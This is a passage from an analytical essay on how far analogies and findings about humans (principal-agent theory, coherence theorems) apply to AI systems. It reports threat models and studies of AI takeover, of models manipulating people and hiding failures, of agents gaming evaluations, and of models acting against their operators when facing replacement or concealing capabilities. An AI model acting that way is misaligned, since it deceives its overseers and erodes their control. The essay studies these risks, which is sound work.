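The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. In her theory, *structure mapping*, a person first lines up the relations and then matches objects by the roles they play. For example, someone who compares electricity (the target) with water (the source) matches wires to pipes and voltage to pressure. Anything connected to the shared system in the source but missing from the target is a candidate inference about the target. A narrow pipe restricts the flow of water, so perhaps a thin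 wire restricts the current.

People prefer *systematic* analogies, in which higher-order relations such as causation tie the matching facts together. In the original version of the theory, a more systematic analogy made an inference more plausible. According to the encyclopedia, this ignores whether a factor promotes or prevents a result. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because ancient Mars was warmer. But cold hinders life, so the closer match gives a weaker reason to expect life there.

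Gentner now lists separate checks on an inference, such as whether it contradicts what we already know about the target. Structure mapping therefore seems more useful for describing how people find analogies than for testing whether those analogies are good.

People are more likely to think of an analogy when two situations look alike on the surface, which is a reason to be wary of analogies between people and chatbots. In one experiment that Gentner cites, people wrote persuasive arguments about situations analogous to the plots of films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film as an analogy, but only 30% did when the surface details differed. A chatbot that writes fluent English in the first person resembles a human being on the surface, so human psychology will come to mind easily as a source, whether or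 not it is the best one.

### Starting from the connection in the source

In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) defends an account that begins with the vertical relations. Bartha also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so the entry's criticisms of the other theories come from someone with a rival theory.

His first principle, *prior association*, requires a clearly stated connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature we want to project onto the target. The connection may be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation. His second principle, *potential for generalisation*, requires that we have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. One such reason would be a *critical disanalogy*, which is a difference between source and target in something the prior association depends on.

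Bartha illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, we might guess that of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the analogy, we start with a proof of the result about rectangles. If the sides are *x* and *y* and the perimeter is fixed, then *x* + *y* = *c* for some constant *c*, and the area is

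*A* = *xy* = *x*(*c* − *x*).

The slope of this curve is *c* − 2*x*, which is zero when *x* = *c*/2. Then *y* = *c*/2 as well, so the rectangle with the largest area is a square.

The proof uses formulas for area and perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and a calculus method for maximizing a function of one variable. Each has a counterpart for boxes, including a similar method for functions of two variables. So although boxes have an extra dimension, we know of no critical disanalogy, and the guess is worth pursuing.

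In this case we can also check it. If *x* + *y* + *z* = *c*, the volume is *xy*(*c* − *x* − *y*). Setting the slope in each direction to zero gives 2*x* + *y* = *c* and *x* + 2*y* = *c*, so all three edges equal *c*/3 and the box is a cube. The analogy gave us a good reason to try to prove this, though it was not itself a proof.

The encyclopedia's version of the example fixes the surface area of the box instead of the length of its edges. The cube has the largest volume in that case too, but someone still had to decide which property of a box corresponds to the perimeter of a rectangle. Finding the corresponding property can be harder with agents. To apply the finding that people ask more for a mug once they own it, we have to decide what would count as ownership for a language model. It might be a line in the model's instructions, a file that only the model can edit, or an account in its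 name.

The winner's curse is a good case for trying the method on AI. It arises because bidders' estimates contain different errors and the winner doesn't allow for having made the highest estimate. AI bidders have no bodies, but this explanation doesn't depend on bodies. If they are all copies of one model and use the same data, though, they may all make the same error, and the winner will no longer be the one who overestimated most, which is a critical disanalogy. Training that taught the agents to lower their bids by the right amount would be another. An auction among agents from different companies, each with its own data, might have neither disanalogy.

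Bartha reduces potential for generalisation to two tests. We must know that at least one of the critical factors in the source has a counterpart in the target, and we must not know that any of them lacks one. Factors that nobody has checked don't count against the argument, so, as with simple induction, it can pass partly because we know so little about the target. The encyclopedia acknowledges that the model may be too permissive, but this matters less because an argument that passes establishes very little.

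### Worth investigating or probably true

"Plausible" has two meanings in this literature. In the *probabilistic* sense, a claim is plausible to the degree that it is reasonable to believe it. In the *modal* sense, a claim is plausible if there is enough initial reason to take it seriously and investigate it. Bartha's tests are meant to establish only modal plausibility.

Philosophers may have disagreed about Reid's argument for life on other planets because they were asking different questions. Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, while Mill apparently rejected it because so many relevant properties of the planets were unknown. Both could be right if Stebbing was asking whether the possibility of life there deserved attention and Mill was asking whether it was likely.

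The discovery of the painkiller meperidine involved both kinds of support. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds for their effect on spasms when he noticed that one of them made the tails of mice curve into an S. Only morphine was known to do this, so he guessed that the new drug might share morphine's narcotic effects. The curved tails were a reason to test the drug for pain relief, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people gave researchers a reason to believe it worked.

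It is hard to turn modal plausibility into a probability. For Bayesians, who represent degrees of belief as probabilities, evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, given background knowledge *K*, if

Pr(*H* | *E*, *K*) > Pr(*H* | *K*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear whether a single proposition *E* can express the content of an analogical argument.

An analogy with firms under competition suggests that advanced AI will become more consistent, while an analogy with clever people suggests that it won't. If both analogies pass Bartha's tests, researchers have reason to investigate both claims. But at most one of the claims can be more likely than not, and the tests don't establish which, if either, is. A possibility of serious harm may justify research, and perhaps precautions, long before anyone can show that the harm is probable. Forecasting what AI systems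 will do requires more than an analogy that has passed these initial tests.

### Facts about both systems

The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. He says people keep adding conditions to such schemes but always end up relying on intuition somewhere. In his view, a particular fact that covers both systems, which he calls the *fact of analogy*, justifies an analogical inference.

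Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and then grow until they joined it. On Earth, the sun lights up mountain peaks before the plains in the same way. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Given that fact, the points of light must be high ground, and Galileo could use geometry to calculate that the highest peaks were about four miles high. Norton remarks that the Earth was only a convenient example. Galileo could equally have used a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose catches the light first.

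An analogy may also be good for one conclusion and bad for another. In the 1930s physicists compared an atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later listed similarities and differences between the two, but they tested the comparison by checking its predictions against measurements, not by weighing one list against the other. It gave the wrong spacing for the energy levels of excited nuclei, but it predicted well when a nucleus would become unstable and split. Similarly, the question "are language models like people?" is probably too general to have a useful answer, since a model could resemble people in how wording affects it but not in how it treats sunk costs.

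Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal logic of analogy, but objects that the fact of analogy is often what researchers are trying to discover. Some nineteenth-century physicists noticed that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, compared this to the notes of a tuning fork, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The search was reasonable, although it failed and they had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks. Bartha argues that on Norton's account it was unjustified. In *Material Theory Responses*, Norton maintains that a general pattern of inference succeeds only where the facts favour it, and that whether they do is itself a factual question.

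Bartha's standard seems right for deciding which experiments to run on AI systems, and Norton's seems closer to what a forecast needs. But Norton's standard faces the extrapolator's circle. Once we have established a fact that covers both people and the AI system, we may not need the findings about people, just as Galileo did not need the Earth to infer that the Moon has mountains.

### Determination rules

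In some cases an analogy can be deductively valid and still depend on the source. Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, wanted to enable a computer to draw conclusions by analogy only when it should. Russell is the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who later became known for his work on the risks of AI. They proposed that a good analogy relies on a *determination rule*, which states that one set of variables determines another:

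*Q* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₘ).

Suppose that what you would pay for a used car depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars match in all six, they are worth the same to you, so if one is worth $5,000, the other is too. You can deduce this without knowing how the six features determine the price, but you need to know the first car's value, because knowing only that matching cars are worth the same doesn't give you a price.

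If we know that everything with *P* has *Q*, and that the target has *P*, we can deduce that it has *Q* without comparing it to a source. Theorems about rational choice are generalisations of this kind, so applying them to an AI system doesn't require an analogy with people.

Determination rules would justify analogies, but we seldom have them. Researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every factor that affects the result, and one purpose of the tests is to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Establishing a complete list of factors is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy.

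We come close to having a rule for two copies of the same language model. If the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the input, the settings, the random numbers and the details of the arithmetic are the same, the output is the same. We can therefore use a result from one copy to predict what another will do under identical conditions. We have no such rule for a person and a language model, because nobody can list the variables that determine their choices, and the two would surely differ in some of them.

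### Formal and material analogy

A *formal analogy* holds when the same mathematics describes both systems. For an electric current *i* in a wire with resistance *R*, and a fluid flowing through a pipe at rate *V̇* with a constant *k* that measures the pipe's resistance, the laws are

Δ*v* = *iR* and Δ*p* = *V̇k*,

where Δ*v* is the difference in voltage along the wire and Δ*p* is the difference in pressure along the pipe. A *material analogy*, in the broad sense, consists of shared properties or causes that we know about from studying the two systems. Hesse used the term more narrowly, for similarities that people can observe without a theory.

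If two systems obey the same equations, whatever follows from the equations holds for both. Engineers can therefore measure the flow of water in a model to predict stresses in a structure they have not yet built. But the shared equations justify no other inferences. Electricity, for example, does not spill out of a cut wire the way water spills out of a cut pipe. Hesse noted that the same equation describes an oval membrane and an acrobat keeping his balance, but she thought this analogy useless for prediction because the terms in the two cases have nothing in common. Some physicists have nevertheless made discoveries by following purely mathematical analogies, and philosophers still disagree about why this worked.

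Researchers need to test whether the same equation holds in both systems. For example, engineers use the friction on a gas flowing through a tube to estimate how fast the gas loses heat to the walls, because friction is easier to measure. They rely on the Reynolds analogy, in which a measure of friction divided by eight equals a measure of heat transfer. *The Material Theory of Induction* reports that this equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

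Expected utility theory establishes a formal analogy between any two agents that satisfy its axioms, such as a careful investor and a trading program. The axioms rule out cyclic preferences, so neither agent can have them. But the axioms do not imply that either agent fears poverty or gets bored, so even if the investor does, the analogy gives us no reason to expect the same of the program.

Findings about human inconsistency usually need a material analogy to apply to AI systems, because we know of no equations that both people and AI systems obey. A formal analogy can also appear without a shared cause, which may be what happened when language models answered surveys the way human shoppers do. If so, the match is a reason to expect similar answers from those models in similar surveys, but not to expect the same relation in what a model buys.

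## What should be shown before a finding is applied to an AI system?

Philosophers of analogy and writers on causal extrapolation mostly work separately, but they ask for many of the same things before they accept that a finding applies elsewhere. The table combines their requirements into seven criteria, though none of these writers proposes the whole list.

| Criterion | Pass | Fail | Not known |
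|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The argument names an exact finding and an exact target | It gives the result, the conditions and the system in question | It says only that people, or AIs, are "irrational" | The developer hasn't disclosed which model or settings it used |
| 2. We know what produces the finding in the source | Experiments favour one explanation, or a proof shows how the result follows | The result came from a flaw in the study or proof | Several explanations survive |
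| 3. The target has the same cause, or meets the theorem's premises | Tests of the system find them | Tests find that one is missing | Nobody has tested, or nobody can yet |
| 4. Someone has looked for the likeliest critical disanalogies | A search found none | A search found one | Nobody looked |
| 5. The measure means the same thing in both | Different ways of measuring agree in both | The score reflects something else in the system | Nobody has checked the score against anything else |
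| 6. The conclusion is no stronger than its support | Its scope, size and confidence match the evidence | "May" in the evidence becomes "will" in the conclusion | The argument doesn't specify how strong its conclusion is |
| 7. The finding adds something to the direct evidence | Without it we would predict something else, or be less sure | Direct tests already settle the question | Nobody has compared the forecast with and without it |

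Both the finding and the target system should be described exactly. This follows from Khosrowi, who requires an extrapolation to answer the question we asked, and from Bartha, who requires a clearly stated connection in the source. A theorem states its premises and conclusion, so the target is usually the vague part, as in "any sufficiently powerful AI". With experiments, the finding is often vague too. For example, "people hate losing things" doesn't specify which people, what they lost or how much they minded.

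Bartha and Steel both want to know why the finding holds in the source. Experimenters try to rule out rival explanations, but several often remain. A theorem's proof shows that its premises are enough for the conclusion. We can test whether a particular premise is also necessary by dropping it and looking for a counterexample.

Steel's toxicologists looked in human cells for evidence that the same cause was at work there, and Norton's fact of analogy plays a similar role. Partial evidence of a shared cause may justify a weak conclusion from an experiment, but a theorem applies only if all its premises hold. Suppose a theorem has five premises and, after testing, each is 90% likely to hold for a system, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the system only nearly meets a premise, the theorem doesn't apply to it unless someone proves a version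 that tolerates small violations.

Even when the cause is present, something else in the target may cancel its effect. An argument can pass Bartha's tests if nobody has looked for a critical disanalogy, so the fourth criterion requires looking for one. If the finding is a theorem, its conclusion holds whenever all its premises do, so the search is for premises that seem to hold but don't. One example is the premise that the agent can choose only among the options in the model.

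The criterion about measurement comes from Pearl and Bareinboim's example of using language skill as a proxy for age, where the same score could correspond to different ages in two cities. For a theorem, the criterion requires that its terms have counterparts in the AI system. If the theorem is about choice, someone has to decide whether a model makes a choice when it writes "I would prefer the first option", or only when it buys something.

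Khosrowi sets a threshold for how much support a conclusion needs, and adds that the threshold can depend on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. An experiment might support the claim that an AI system will show some effect without supporting any claim about the size of that effect. A conclusion that rests on a theorem can be no more certain than the claim that the system meets the theorem's premises.

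Khosrowi also requires the imported finding to make a difference to the conclusion. It can do so when there is little other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from the Peruvian Andes. Potters in Peru today use such marks to reclaim their own pots from a shared kiln, so archaeologists inferred that the Moche probably did too. A theorem is useful in a similar way if we can check its premises in easy cases and use it to predict behaviour in hard ones. It adds nothing if we can only check the premises by waiting for the behaviour it predicts.

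Counting how many criteria an argument meets isn't enough to judge it. An argument that meets every criterion except the third is still a bad argument, because exact wording can't make up for a missing cause. If it fails only the seventh, its conclusion still stands, but on other evidence. An answer of "not known" doesn't rule out running an experiment, but a forecast that depends on the unknown has to be conditional, such as "if the system has this cause, it will probably behave in this way."

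### Delegating to someone who knows more

*Principal-agent theory* is the economics of delegation, in which a *principal* gives work to an *agent* who has different interests and more information than she does. Economists call the problem *moral hazard* when the principal can't see what the agent does, and *adverse selection* when she can't see what kind of agent he is.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine. The owner can't see whether her employee works hard. If he does, the chance of finding $2,000 of gold is 2/3, and otherwise it is 1/3. When he doesn't find that much, he finds $500. Effort is unpleasant, so on a fixed wage he shirks. He has no other job to go to, so she pays him nothing and expects

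1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000.

If she offers him $100 for a large find, and this is enough to make him work, she expects

2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500 ≈ $1,433.

Hard work raises his expected bonus from about $33 to about $67, so he will work hard if the effort costs him no more than $33. If it costs exactly $33, his expected bonus exceeds that cost by about $33, a surplus economists call an *agency rent*. If the owner could watch him work, she could pay him $33 and keep the surplus.

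The rent also depends on her being unable to fine him. Suppose she could take $33 from him after a small find and pay him $67 after a large one. The gap is still $100, so he still works, but his average pay falls to $33. If he cares only about his average pay, the rent disappears.

### The exchange over catastrophic agency failure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described two ways people might lose control of the future to AI. In the first, they lose it gradually, because machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals we can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals we actually have, such as fewer crimes. Automated law enforcement might therefore suppress complaints and hide its failures, and investors might be surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking their money has done some good. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence. They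 do well in training because that helps them gain influence, and they remain useful until a war or some other crisis, when many fail at once and people can't recover control. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default.

The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that economists' work on agency does not support the worry that smarter AI agents would make delegation much worse. He expected losses to grow roughly in proportion to what agents do for us. If they do twice as much, we lose about twice as much to poor delegation and are still better off. Economists have found that hidden actions, noisy results and coordination among agents, among other things, make delegation harder, but not that smarter agents do, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly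 rational agents and still predict modest rents. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing among cleverer advisers. He put the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, replied with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya deposed its ten-year-old king, Athitayawong, after 36 days on the throne. Armstrong argued that economists study agents whom strong institutions will punish, and that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it.

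A commenter objected that Armstrong had selected his cases, and said we should ask whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult rulers. We would need that comparison to find out whether a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely. But Armstrong didn't need it to show that Hanson's conclusion depends on enforcement.

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) gave the most thorough reply. Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said it did not. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and make people richer in absolute terms, while people's share of influence over the future shrank. The worst losses would come later, from what the systems did with their wealth. For example, if an employee buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, the death is not an agency rent.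 On this reading, Hanson and Christiano were largely talking about different losses.

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, which they associate with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a suddenly much more capable system pursues a simple goal by means its designers never thought of. This would be a huge agency failure, but most economic models rule it out by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent. Carlier and Davidson asked Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist, about an AI system whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide. He replied that if one way to do this would kill everyone, and the principal hadn't thought of it, she could end up rewarding the system for killing everyone. He thought economists might have neglected such cases because the conclusion is so immediate.

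### What principal-agent theory supports

Hanson's argument does not clearly meet the first criterion, because his finding is a generalisation about a large body of work. "Economists have not found that smarter agents are worse" could mean that they looked and found nothing, or that they never looked. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively, asked several contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. A model in which the principal and agent are both perfectly rational can't show what happens as the gap in rationality widens, so the absence of the finding is weak evidence that smarter agents are not worse.

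Individual models do better on the second criterion. In the gold mine model, we know exactly where the rent comes from. But as the fine showed, changing one assumption can remove the rent, which is why Carlier and Davidson call such models brittle.

A recent model built for AI has the same difficulty. In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, firms' AI agents divide computing capacity between productive work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. When agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining productive work becomes more profitable at the margin, which discourages further diversion. But if diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, it reduces the expected return on productive work, and the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter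 asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied little diversion, but such estimates don't establish how much AI agents actually divert.

One commenter on Hanson's post thought such criticisms were generic excuses, since no body of theory can cover every combination of assumptions. That is a fair reply to a critic who says only that the assumptions might be wrong, but not to one who names an assumption the conclusion depends on and gives a reason to think it fails for AI, as Armstrong did with enforcement. Carlier and Davidson were less worried about enforcement because they expected people to stop using AI systems that broke agreements. This assumes that people would notice in time and could do without the systems.

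Rauba and colleagues argue that the causes of agency problems are present in AI systems. An AI agent supervising another doesn't automatically see what the other has read, can't easily interpret its weights and may not see its reasoning. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite simulations in which models that faced replacement acted against the interests of those they worked for.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that an artificial agent has no interests of its own and so doesn't shirk out of a preference for leisure. It may still depart from what the principal wants, because nobody can write down an objective completely. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly might close them unresolved.

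Only some findings depend on this possible disanalogy. The prediction that hidden actions will cause losses requires only that the system pursue something other than what the principal wants, which a badly written objective is enough to cause. But the prediction that a bonus will solve the problem requires a system that responds to bonuses. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages in the models, but this helps only if the system values computing power. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, likewise argues that the conventional solutions have limits when the agent is an AI.

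Unawareness is another likely disanalogy, and economists have studied it more since 2020. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) analyse a buyer who hasn't thought of all the costs a contractor might have. If she has overlooked only high costs, the contractors who have them will tell her, because otherwise her offers will be too low to cover them. But nobody will tell her if she has overlooked only low costs, because the news would make every contractor look worse.

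That result is less immediate than the one about carbon dioxide, but it suggests a hypothesis to test, that an AI system more capable than its developer realises may have no incentive to reveal it. However, a low-cost contractor stays silent because he keeps the extra profit, and we don't know whether an AI system would gain anything comparable. The model is also about the price of a contract and doesn't include catastrophic actions.

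### A direct test of moral hazard

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to incentives as the theory predicts. In a two-player game, a model could answer an easy question and earn 0.35 points, or pay a cost *k* to find out about a danger to its partner. Paying secured a team reward worth one point in total, and the model's share of it was α. Helping therefore gained the model α and cost it 0.35 + *k*, so a model that cared only about its own points should help when

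α > 0.35 + *k*.

Malenfant varied the share and the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the predicted boundary, with average errors between 0.013 and 0.030. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lost it points, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes put the partner's safety first.

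In a version where the models played the whole game together, Fable 5 had almost stopped paying for information when it cost 0.15, although the pair would have gained from it up to a cost of 0.30. So the same model was much more helpful than self-interest predicts in one setting, but in another it mostly stopped buying information that would have benefited both players.

We don't know whether these payoffs mean to a model what wages mean to a worker. They are numbers in a prompt, and a model that tracks them may be following an instruction to maximise points. Malenfant also found that the models' success as a team didn't show that they were warning each other. After automatic optimisation of its prompt, Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most attractive option was always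 the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern, and to zero when he reversed it.

Economic theory was useful here because it supplied a numerical prediction that nobody would have reached by watching chatbots. Now that we have the results, the theory adds little to a forecast of how these models will play this game. It could still help forecast behavior in new settings, particularly for the models whose choices tracked the boundary.

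Principal-agent theory therefore gives good reason to look for losses from hidden actions and badly specified objectives when people delegate to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) made a suitably limited claim in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, proposing economists' work on incomplete contracts as a useful framework for the problem. The theory doesn't show that the losses from advanced AI will stay modest or that delegation will end in catastrophe, because the models that predict modest losses mostly leave out the features in dispute.

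Someone who says that AI agents will resemble human ones is making a claim about AI and should give a reason for it, as should someone who says they will differ. Hanson puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is different, but putting it only on them assumes likeness by default, as in simple induction.

### What symmetry requires

*Symmetrical treatment* of two findings means asking the same questions about both, and requiring equal support for conclusions that are equally strong and would do equal harm if wrong. The verdicts can still differ. If a system demonstrably meets a theorem's premises but lacks the cause of some human error, a fair judge will apply the theorem to the system but not the finding about that error.

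The amount of evidence required may depend on the decision, but it should not depend on who is making the argument. A government might fund research into a danger that is 5% likely, but want much better evidence before it bans a product.

Two people can also treat evidence identically and still disagree, because they started from different beliefs. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds someone gave a claim beforehand by a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Ana and Ben hear of a finding about firms that is twice as probable if advanced AI will be coherent as if it won't be. Their odds for coherence change as follows:

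Ana: 1/4 × 2 = 1/2

Ben: 4 × 2 = 8

Ana now gives coherence a probability of about 33%, and Ben about 89%. They weighed the evidence the same way, so the whole difference comes from the probabilities they started with.

Next they hear of a finding about human inconsistency that is equally strong evidence in the other direction, with a ratio of 1/2. Ana returns to 1/4. Ben should return to 4, but he says that people are not AI systems, gives the finding no weight, and stays at 8. His objection may be good, but firms are not AI systems either, and he didn't ask how much that weakened the first finding.

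Ben might answer that he is confident in coherence, so he suspects the second study went wrong. But his starting odds already include that confidence, and the ratio should already allow for the chance of error in the study. If he gives the study less weight because he dislikes its result, he counts his confidence twice.

People can also disagree about the ratio itself, for example because one thinks language models share a mechanism with people and the other doesn't. This is an ordinary factual disagreement, but symmetry requires each person to apply the same belief about the mechanism wherever it is relevant, including where it weakens their own position.

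### Can one list cover every case?

Norton's work suggests an objection to any such list. If particular facts justify each inference, general criteria are either redundant or a hindrance. He is right that the seven criteria can't decide a case by themselves, because no general rule could specify which differences between a person and a language model are critical.

A general question can still help people find the facts that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would cause harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. Another court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But the principle didn't cover a workman injured by a defective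 crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about its defects.

Someone counting similarities might have grouped the crane with the lift, since both machines raise heavy things. The judges needed to know the facts of each accident, and they knew which facts to look for because the first decision stated what it depended on. The criteria about causes and disanalogies likewise require a statement of what the finding depends on.

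The objection is stronger for thresholds. Khosrowi concedes that how relevant the original evidence must remain depends on the case, and that little more can be said in general. Two careful people could accept all seven criteria and still disagree about whether points in a game are enough like wages. They would need an experiment to make progress, such as one that varies what the model can do with its points.

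## What do the coherence theorems assume, and do AI systems meet the assumptions?

Omohundro claims that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or give up resources for nothing. This claim draws on two groups of findings: theorems about which preferences fit a utility function, and results about which beliefs or preferences lead to a guaranteed loss. People often cite them together, and much of the dispute is about whether the two are connected.

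### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem about preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It is about *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT), in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), lists its four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

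- *Completeness*: the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, then for any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1 it prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that it prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to Y, and Y to *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z.

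Independence means that if you prefer a trip to Rome to a trip to Oslo, you also prefer a 10% chance of Rome to a 10% chance of Oslo, with a 90% chance of staying home either way. Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it implies that someone who prefers two dollars to one, and one dollar to death, must accept some tiny risk of death for the extra dollar.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

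Σ P_X(*o*) · *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ P_Y(*o*) · *u*(*o*),

where P_X(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in lottery X. Because the theorem runs in both directions, no utility function can represent an agent that violates even one axiom. But the theorem takes the probabilities as given, and it doesn't mention trades, losses or opponents.

### De Finetti's theorem and a Dutch book

Bruno de Finetti's theorem is about beliefs, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using it to test and train language models. Suppose an agent assigns a number *p*(E) between 0 and 1 to each of a finite list of events. It treats each number as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and it will buy or sell any number of tickets at these prices. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose. De Finetti proved that no Dutch book can be made against the agent if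 and only if its numbers fit some probability measure, which roughly means that they obey the ordinary rules of probability.

Suppose the agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. A bookmaker sells it one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for $1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If its probabilities had been 0.5 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it for 90 cents and made 10 cents.

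Andrews uses the size of the best Dutch book as a measure of incoherence. In state of the world *ω*, the bookmaker's profit is

Π(*ω*) = Σ *b*ᵢ · (1ᵢ(*ω*) − *p*(Eᵢ)),

where *b*ᵢ is the number of tickets he buys on event Eᵢ (negative if he sells), and 1ᵢ(*ω*) is 1 if that event happens and 0 if not. To make agents comparable, Andrews limits the total stake to one ticket. Here the bookmaker does best by selling half a ticket on each event:

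Rain: −½ × (1 − 0.6) − ½ × (0 − 0.5) = 0.05

No rain: −½ × (0 − 0.6) − ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05

So he can guarantee himself five cents for each whole ticket he trades. A coherent agent scores zero, even if it gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.99 and no rain 0.01. The theorem constrains how the agent's beliefs fit together but not what it wants.

### A money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with an academic in 1955 whom a dean has offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 (C), which pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C, because it is more prestigious for slightly less money, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap:

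A → C → B → A, at a cost of 3 × $20 = $60.

The candidate now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again.

A candidate who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this. He sees that if he takes B he will then buy back A, so at the second offer he is choosing between C and a more expensive A. He prefers C, so he stops there.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to settle on A immediately for $20. If the candidate refuses, he can take B, and if he refuses that too, he can either keep A or take C. The candidate reasons backwards: he would take C over A at the end, so he would take B over C in the middle. His first decision is therefore between paying $20 for A and ending up with B. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

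This version works even on someone with perfect foresight, but it assumes that the candidate's preferences stay the same throughout. Gustafsson also assumes *Decision-Tree Separability*, which means that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. With this assumption, he defends completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump.

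### The coherence argument

Thornley reconstructs the argument about AI as follows:

1. Theorems show that any agent we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Paying the dean $20 for a contract you could have kept for free is an example. People who use the argument usually add that such agents tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, but none of these theorems establishes that.

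Many critics have attacked the second premise or the further step, but Thornley attacks the first premise. He examined the theorems cited for it and found that none establishes it. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, in Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, or in the similar theorem of Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but only those that result from incoherent beliefs.

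The *complete class theorem* comes closest. It covers policies for choosing actions based on observations. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

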